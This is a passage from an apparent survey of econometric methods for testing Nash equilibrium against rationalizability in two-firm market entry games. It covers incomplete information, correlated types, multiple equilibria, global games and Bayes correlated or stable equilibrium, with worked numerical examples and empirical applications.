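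Data can refute pure equilibrium in this setting. If the feature makes firm 1 more profitable, more markets can support two firms and fewer have none. If it makes firm 1 less profitable, the reverse happens. The share of markets with two firms and the share with none therefore can't both rise or both fall. If the feature raised the first share from 10 to 15 per cent and the second from 25 to 28 per cent, no payoffs or shock distribution could reconcile the data with pure equilibrium. Liao proves that this is the only restriction pure equilibrium imposes here.

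The restriction can fail if firms play mixed equilibria. Let α1 = α2 = −1 and suppose the feature moves a market from t = (−0.1, 0.2) to t = (0.1, 0.2). In the first case, firm 2 enters alone. In the second, if the firms play the mixed equilibrium, neither enters with probability 0.72 and both enter with probability 0.02, so the shares of both outcomes rise from zero.

One set of payoffs can allow many outcome distributions under level-2 rationality, so Liao defines strong and weak versions of refutability and confirmability. A model is in the *strongly non-refutable set* of pure equilibrium if pure equilibrium could have produced each outcome distribution the model allows, and in the *weakly non-refutable set* if it could have produced at least one. The weak set contains every model in Liao's setting, since level-2 rational firms may happen to play equilibria. The strong set contains only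 models whose outcome distributions all satisfy the restriction on the two shares.

The *confirmable sets* contain the models for which all of the outcome distributions (in the strong version), or at least one (in the weak version), could have come only from pure equilibrium. Both sets are empty because level-2 rational firms with the same payoffs can do anything that equilibrium firms do. No data can therefore confirm pure equilibrium against level-2 rationality.

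This conclusion depends partly on how Liao labels the models. Liao counts level-2 rational firms that happen to play an equilibrium in every market as an alternative to pure equilibrium, but Kashaev and Salcedo would count their play as Nash. The conclusion still holds under their definition as long as some markets are empty at both values of the feature. The researcher can always assume that in a few of those markets either firm would have profited from entering alone, but each stayed out because it wrongly expected the other to enter. Liao's setting doesn't fix the distribution of the shocks, so the researcher can change it slightly to allow for these markets.

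Knowing the payoff parameters can change this. Suppose α1 = α2 = −1 and profits are known to be independent standard normal variables. If exactly 25.0 per cent of markets are empty and exactly 2.5 per cent have two firms, dominance accounts for all of these markets. Exactly one firm must then enter every market in the multiplicity region, as pure equilibrium predicts. Those frequencies would confirm equilibrium without any exclusion restriction, though most others would not. However, no finite sample can establish that both shares exactly equal their lower limits.

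Liao also proves that if some outcome distribution could have come either from models that satisfy a hypothesis or from models that violate it, no test can both limit false rejections to a chosen rate and detect every violation in large enough samples. Without conditions such as Kashaev and Salcedo's, a test of equilibrium can detect only departures that produce outcome frequencies no equilibrium could produce.

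## When each player's payoff is private information

The tests so far assumed that both firms know t1 and t2. In many markets, a firm knows its own costs well but can only estimate its rival's. Take α1 = α2 = −4 and t2 = 3 again, and suppose firm 2 knows only that its rival's monopoly profit is above 4 in 30 per cent of such markets and below 0 in 20 per cent. After deleting the rival's dominated actions, firm 2 can conclude that the rival enters with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. Firm 2 expects to profit from entering if that probability is below 3/4, so these bounds don't settle whether it should enter.

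### Narrowing beliefs round by round

Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer turn this reasoning into a recursion. Let t_i = x_i − e_i. Both firms know x_i, which reflects public features of the market, but only firm i knows e_i, which is standard normal and independent of the other firm's. If firm 1 expects its rival to enter with probability π2, it enters when e1 is at most x1 + α1 · π2. For anyone who doesn't know e1, the probability that firm 1 enters is therefore Φ(x1 + α1 · π2).

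A firm that is merely rational can hold any belief about its rival. A firm that also believes its rival is rational can rule out some probabilities, a firm that believes its rival has done the same can rule out more, and so on. Let L_i(k) and U_i(k) be the lowest and highest probabilities of entry by firm i that a level-k rational rival can expect. Then L_i(1) = 0 and U_i(1) = 1, and for higher k

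L1(k) = Φ(x1 + α1 · U2(k − 1)) and U1(k) = Φ(x1 + α1 · L2(k − 1)),

with the same formulas for firm 2. The lower limit for one firm depends on the upper limit for the other because a competitor that expects more entry enters less. From the second round on, the firms also need to know the distribution from which each other's e is drawn.

The table shows the limits in two examples in which the firms have the same x and α.

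| Level of rationality | x = 1, α = −1 | x = 1.5, α = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.500 to 0.841 | 0.067 to 0.933 |
| 3 | 0.563 to 0.691 | 0.097 to 0.903 |
| 4 | 0.621 to 0.669 | 0.113 to 0.887 |
| 5 | 0.630 to 0.648 | 0.123 to 0.877 |
| Every level | 0.640 | 0.140 to 0.860 |

When firms know each other's payoffs, two rounds always eliminate every choice that can be eliminated. When payoffs are private, every round eliminates more, because a normal shock is sometimes large enough to make either action the better one. In the first example, a level-1 firm is undecided if its monopoly profit is between 0 and 1. At level 2 it is undecided only between 0.500 and 0.841, and at level 3 only between 0.563 and 0.691. The range converges to 0.640, the only entry probability that satisfies π = Φ(1 − π). This is the game's *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which each firm takes the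 best action given its private information and a correct belief about how often its rival enters.

In the second example, the limits stop at 0.140 and 0.860. Any pair of entry probabilities in the square between these limits is rationalizable, and the square contains three equilibria. In one, both firms enter with probability 0.5. The other two are at opposite corners of the square, where one firm enters with probability 0.140 and the other with 0.860.

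The size of α determines which case applies. If a firm's belief that its rival will enter rises by one percentage point, its own entry probability falls by at most 0.399 · |α| points, where 0.399 is the peak of the normal density. If both α's are smaller than about 2.5 in size, each round of elimination shrinks the gap between the limits by at least a fixed proportion, so only one equilibrium remains. Because α is measured in standard deviations of the private part of profit, making that part a third as variable changes α from −1 to −3. Several equilibria can therefore appear when firms know each other's profits more precisely.

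### Testing equilibrium and levels of rationality

When there is only one equilibrium, a researcher can hardly distinguish equilibrium play from play that survives a few rounds of deletion. In the first example, level-4 rational firms enter with a probability between 0.630 and 0.648. With 1,000 markets, the standard error of an entry rate near 0.64 is 0.015, almost the width of that range.

When there are several equilibria, equilibrium and rationalizability make different predictions after any number of rounds. In all three equilibria of the second example, the two entry probabilities add up to one, so both firms enter as often as neither does. The share of markets with two firms is 12 per cent in each asymmetric equilibrium and 25 per cent in the symmetric one, and pooling markets from different equilibria gives a share between those figures. Rationalizability allows any share from 2 to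 74 per cent. The share reaches 74 per cent if each firm expects the other to enter 14 per cent of the time, because both then enter 86 per cent of the time.

The limits can also be used to test how far the firms reason. Suppose x = 1 and α = −1, and each firm enters 75 per cent of markets. Level-1 rational firms can enter between 50.0 and 84.1 per cent of the time, so the data are consistent with level-1 rationality. Level-2 rational firms can enter at most 69.1 per cent of the time, so some firms are not level-2 rational. These firms must think their rivals enter less often than a rational firm would if it were certain that its own rival would enter.

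A failed test puts an upper bound on the level of rationality, but firms can pass without being level-2 rational. Suppose 41 per cent of firms are sure that their rival will stay out and the rest are sure that it will enter. The first group enters 84.1 per cent of markets and the second 50.0 per cent, which averages 64.0 per cent, the equilibrium rate. Yet none of these firms is level-2 rational, because a level-2 rational firm knows that its rival has a dominant action in many markets, so it can't be sure of either choice.

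If the researcher doesn't know the payoffs, Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer find all the parameter values that level-1 rationality permits, then check whether any of them also satisfies the limits for level k. If none does, they reject the joint hypothesis that all players are at least level-k rational and the model's other assumptions hold. An entry rate of 75 per cent in a single kind of market can't lead to rejection, because equilibrium fits it perfectly if α = −0.43.

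As in the last section, the researcher can learn α from markets where the rival is almost certain to enter, if all firms are at least level-2 rational. If a firm with x = 1 enters half of those markets, α must be −1, and the 75 per cent rate in the other markets then contradicts level-2 rationality. If the researcher assumes only level-1 rationality, even covariates with unlimited range give only an upper bound on α, because firms may always expect less competition than they will face.

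### When private payoffs are correlated

The examples assume that the two firms' private payoffs are independent. This would fail if a new factory raised demand for both firms and each had its own rough estimate of the increase. Liu, Vuong and Xu (2018), in *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types*, work out every restriction that equilibrium places on the data when private payoffs may be correlated. They assume that firms play the same equilibrium in all markets with the same observed features, and that each firm enters whenever its private shock is below some cutoff.

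With no further assumptions, equilibrium can explain any data in which all four outcomes occur. The researcher can set both α's to zero and choose a correlation between the shocks that reproduces the frequencies. If the shocks are independent of the observed features, some data can contradict equilibrium, because markets with the same entry rates for each firm must then have the same rate of joint entry. Suppose firm 1 enters 60 per cent of markets and firm 2 enters 50 per cent, whether or not the market is near an airport. If both enter in 35 per cent of the markets near an airport and 25 per cent of the others, the data contradict equilibrium under this independence assumption.

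If the two shocks are also independent of each other, the only restriction is that the firms' choices must be independent in markets with the same features. The researcher cannot use any of the three versions to show that the firms affect each other without an excluded covariate, meaning one that directly affects only one firm's payoff, because a model in which the firms ignore each other always fits equally well. If the distance to firm 2's network changes how often firm 1 enters, firm 1 must be reacting to firm 2.

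Independent choices are also weak evidence that beliefs are correct. In the second example, firms that wrongly expect little competition each enter 86 per cent of the time, but they choose independently and so pass the test.

The cutoff assumption can also fail if private payoffs are strongly correlated. In an example from Liu and colleagues, x1 = 1, α1 = −2, and firm 2 enters whenever its shock is negative. Suppose the correlation between the shocks is 0.9. If firm 1's monopoly profit is 0.5, it infers that firm 2's profit is probably low too. It expects firm 2 to enter with probability 0.15, so it enters, with an expected profit of 0.2. If its monopoly profit is 1.5, it expects firm 2 to enter with probability 0.85 and stays out to avoid an expected loss of 0.2. Firm 1 uses a cutoff only if the correlation is at most 0.78.

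### Correlated choices as a sign of several equilibria

If private payoffs are independent, two firms that always play the same equilibrium make independent choices. De Paula and Tang (2011), in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games with Incomplete Information*, therefore treat correlated choices as a sign that the data come from several equilibria. In the second example, suppose firm 1 is the frequent entrant in half the markets and firm 2 in the other half. Each firm then enters half of all markets, but both enter only 12 per cent of them, compared with 25 per cent if they chose independently.

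The sign of the correlation also shows whether the players are competitors. A competitor enters less often when its rival enters more often, so their entry rates move in opposite directions from one equilibrium to another, while partners' entry rates move together. This holds without any assumption about the distribution of the private payoffs or about which equilibria are more common.

Even if every market has only one equilibrium, the researcher can find the sign of α1 with an excluded covariate. Among markets that are the same for firm 1 but differ for firm 2, firm 1 responds to changes in firm 2's entry rate, so the correlation between the two firms' entry decisions has the same sign as α1. De Paula and Tang applied their test to the timing of commercials on American radio stations. They confirmed Andrew Sweeting's 2009 finding that stations' incentives to air commercials simultaneously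 are stronger during rush hour and in smaller markets.

The method assumes equilibrium. If firms' beliefs are rationalizable but wrong, and vary from market to market, their choices can be correlated too.

Correlated choices may also come from something both firms know and the researcher does not. Suppose α = −1, and x is 1.5 in half the markets and 0.5 in the rest, for reasons absent from the data. Each kind of market has one equilibrium, in which each firm enters with probability 0.768 when x is 1.5 and 0.500 when x is 0.5. Both firms enter 42.0 per cent of all markets, compared with 40.2 per cent if their choices were independent. In a large sample, the researcher would find a positive correlation and wrongly conclude that the firms gain from each other's presence.

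Aguirregabiria and Mira (2019), in *Identification of games of incomplete information with multiple equilibria and unobserved heterogeneity*, show how to separate the two explanations. They use the independence of private payoffs to split the data into groups of markets with different entry probabilities, then use excluded covariates to work out the payoffs in each group. If two groups have the same payoffs, they must be playing different equilibria. If their payoffs differ, the groups differ in something the researcher didn't observe. The first step requires at least three players, and with three players and two actions it can separate at most two groups. They also give an example in which doing both steps at once can work with two players. The researcher has to know the distribution of the private payoffs in advance.

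Correlated private payoffs cause the same problem, because they make choices correlated even in a single equilibrium. They can also create new equilibria. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, where x = 1 and α = −2 for both firms, there is one equilibrium if the correlation between the shocks is at most 0.22 and at least three if it is higher.

*Testable Implications of Multiple Equilibria in Discrete Games with Correlated Types* (de Paula and Tang, 2020) allows for correlation between the private information of players in the same game by comparing players from different games. Suppose husbands and wives decide whether to retire, and couples in the same region tend to settle on the same equilibrium. A husband's private reasons may be correlated with his own wife's, but not with those of the woman next door. If his choice is correlated with that woman's, different regions must be playing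 different equilibria. In the paper's simulated two-player games with α = −2 and a correlation of 0.5, the covariance between choices in paired games is −0.030 when a tenth of the pairs play the rarer equilibrium and −0.084 when half do.

The test is valid only if neighbouring couples' private payoffs are unrelated. If a regional employer offered early retirement to both husbands and wives, neighbours' choices would be correlated even if the data contained only one equilibrium. The researcher therefore has to group games by something that affects couples' customs but not their payoffs.

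### Small doubts that select one outcome

In the examples above, firms that knew more about each other could have more equilibria. This changes if the players are uncertain about something that matters to both. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies *global games*, in which each player observes the true payoffs with a small error. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) works through one of Van Damme and Carlsson's examples. Two investors each earn θ if both invest, while one who invests alone earns θ − 1, so t_i = θ − 1 and α_i = 1. If both know θ and it is between 0 and 1, neither has a dominant action, and it is an equilibrium for both to invest and also for neither to invest.

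Suppose that each investor sees only a signal, equal to θ plus an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.1, and otherwise knows nothing about θ. An investor with a signal below 0 expects to lose money whatever the other does, and so doesn't invest. An investor with a signal slightly above 0 knows this and thinks there is nearly an even chance that the other's signal is below 0, so investing isn't worthwhile either. This reasoning rules out investing for signals below 0.148. Repeating it raises the limit to 0.245, then 0.314, and eventually to 1/2. The same argument, starting from high signals, shows that an investor with a signal above 1/2 invests.

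The limit is 1/2 however small the error is, because an investor whose signal is at the cutoff always thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be above or below it. The argument has to start from signals at which one action is dominant, so it fails if both investors are certain that θ is between 0 and 1. The dominance regions therefore affect play at payoffs well outside them, even when the investors think θ is very unlikely to be in them.

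With small errors, the surviving equilibrium is the *risk-dominant* one, a criterion that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed. It is the pure equilibrium with the larger product of the losses that the two players would suffer by deviating alone. At t = (0.4, 0.7) and α1 = α2 = −1, the product is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 if firm 1 enters alone and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 if firm 2 does, so firm 2 enters alone. If firms observe payoffs in this way, almost the whole multiplicity region disappears, and rationality alone determines which pure equilibrium they play. An empty market at t = (0.4, 0.7) would then be evidence against rationality, not just against equilibrium.

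Different small doubts about payoffs can select different outcomes. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, prove that any rationalizable action can become the only rationalizable one after a small change in a player's beliefs about payoffs, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on.

An entry game with t1 = t2 = 3 and α1 = α2 = −4 shows how this can lead both firms to enter. Suppose both firms know these payoffs, but firm 1 wrongly thinks firm 2 believes firm 1's monopoly profit is 5, and firm 2 makes the same mistake about firm 1. Firm 1 then expects firm 2 to conclude that firm 1 will certainly enter, and so to stay out. Entering is therefore firm 1's only rationalizable action. The same is true of firm 2, so both enter and lose 1. The mistake can also lie any number of steps further up the chain of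 beliefs, where no survey of the firms would find it.

A prediction therefore survives every small error in the assumed beliefs only if it holds for all rationalizable actions. No prediction does so in the multiplicity region, so equilibrium, risk dominance and any other refinement depend there on describing the players' information exactly. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that the theorem requires players to doubt everything they might take for granted about payoffs, which is often too demanding. For example, if it were common knowledge that no firm's monopoly profit could exceed 4, the chain above could not start with a belief that firm 1 earns 5.

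### Estimating payoffs without fixing the information

Researchers rarely know what firms know, and some estimators no longer require them to specify it fully. Lorenzo Magnolfi and Camilla Roncoroni use *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, a concept from Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. The researcher specifies only the minimum each firm knows, such as its own payoff. As in the correlated equilibrium described earlier, a mediator advises each firm privately, but this one knows all the payoffs and can base the advice on them. Any equilibrium that firms could reach with more information than the minimum corresponds to some rule for giving advice, so the method covers all such equilibria.

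If no Bayes correlated equilibrium fits the data at any payoffs, the researcher can reject equilibrium without worrying that the firms knew more than the model assumed. But this generality means the data may no longer determine the payoffs exactly, as Aguirregabiria and Mira point out.

*Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2021) gets tighter estimates by assuming that firms see who is in the market and can still change their decisions. In a *Bayes stable equilibrium*, no firm wants to change its action after seeing everyone's actions and learning what they reveal about the market. Suppose each firm would earn 0.4 alone in the market. The market can stay empty only if neither firm knows this, since a firm that knew would enter. If the firms know all the payoffs, the only stable outcomes are the pure Nash equilibria.

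Koh applied the method to the locations of McDonald's and Burger King in the United States. Under assumptions about information that researchers often make, no payoffs fitted the data. With no such assumptions, the range of possible payoffs was too wide to be useful. He obtained informative estimates by assuming that McDonald's knows its own payoff accurately while Burger King may know nothing about its own. Under the same assumptions about information, the set of payoffs that fitted the data was at most 5 per cent as large with his method as with Bayes correlated equilibrium, measured by the product of the confidence intervals. A researcher who assumed that both chains knew all the payoffs might have rejected equilibrium when that assumption was wrong.

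Firms can also choose how much to find out. In Jeong (2025), *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition*, firms are unsure even of their own profits and pay more for more precise information. The optimal rule resembles the logit form of quantal response, with the cost of information replacing mistakes as the source of randomness. If a firm's unit cost of information is 0.5 and it enters 60 per cent of markets on average, it enters 36 per cent of the markets where it would lose 0.5. A researcher who knew the actual profits and counted these entries as dominated choices would call the firm irrational, although more precise information would have cost the firm more than it saved.

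Jeong shows that researchers can use excluded covariates to recover both the payoffs and the costs of information. Jeong applies the method to route entry by US airlines and finds that low-cost carriers learn less about a route's profitability than other airlines, and spend less on learning it.
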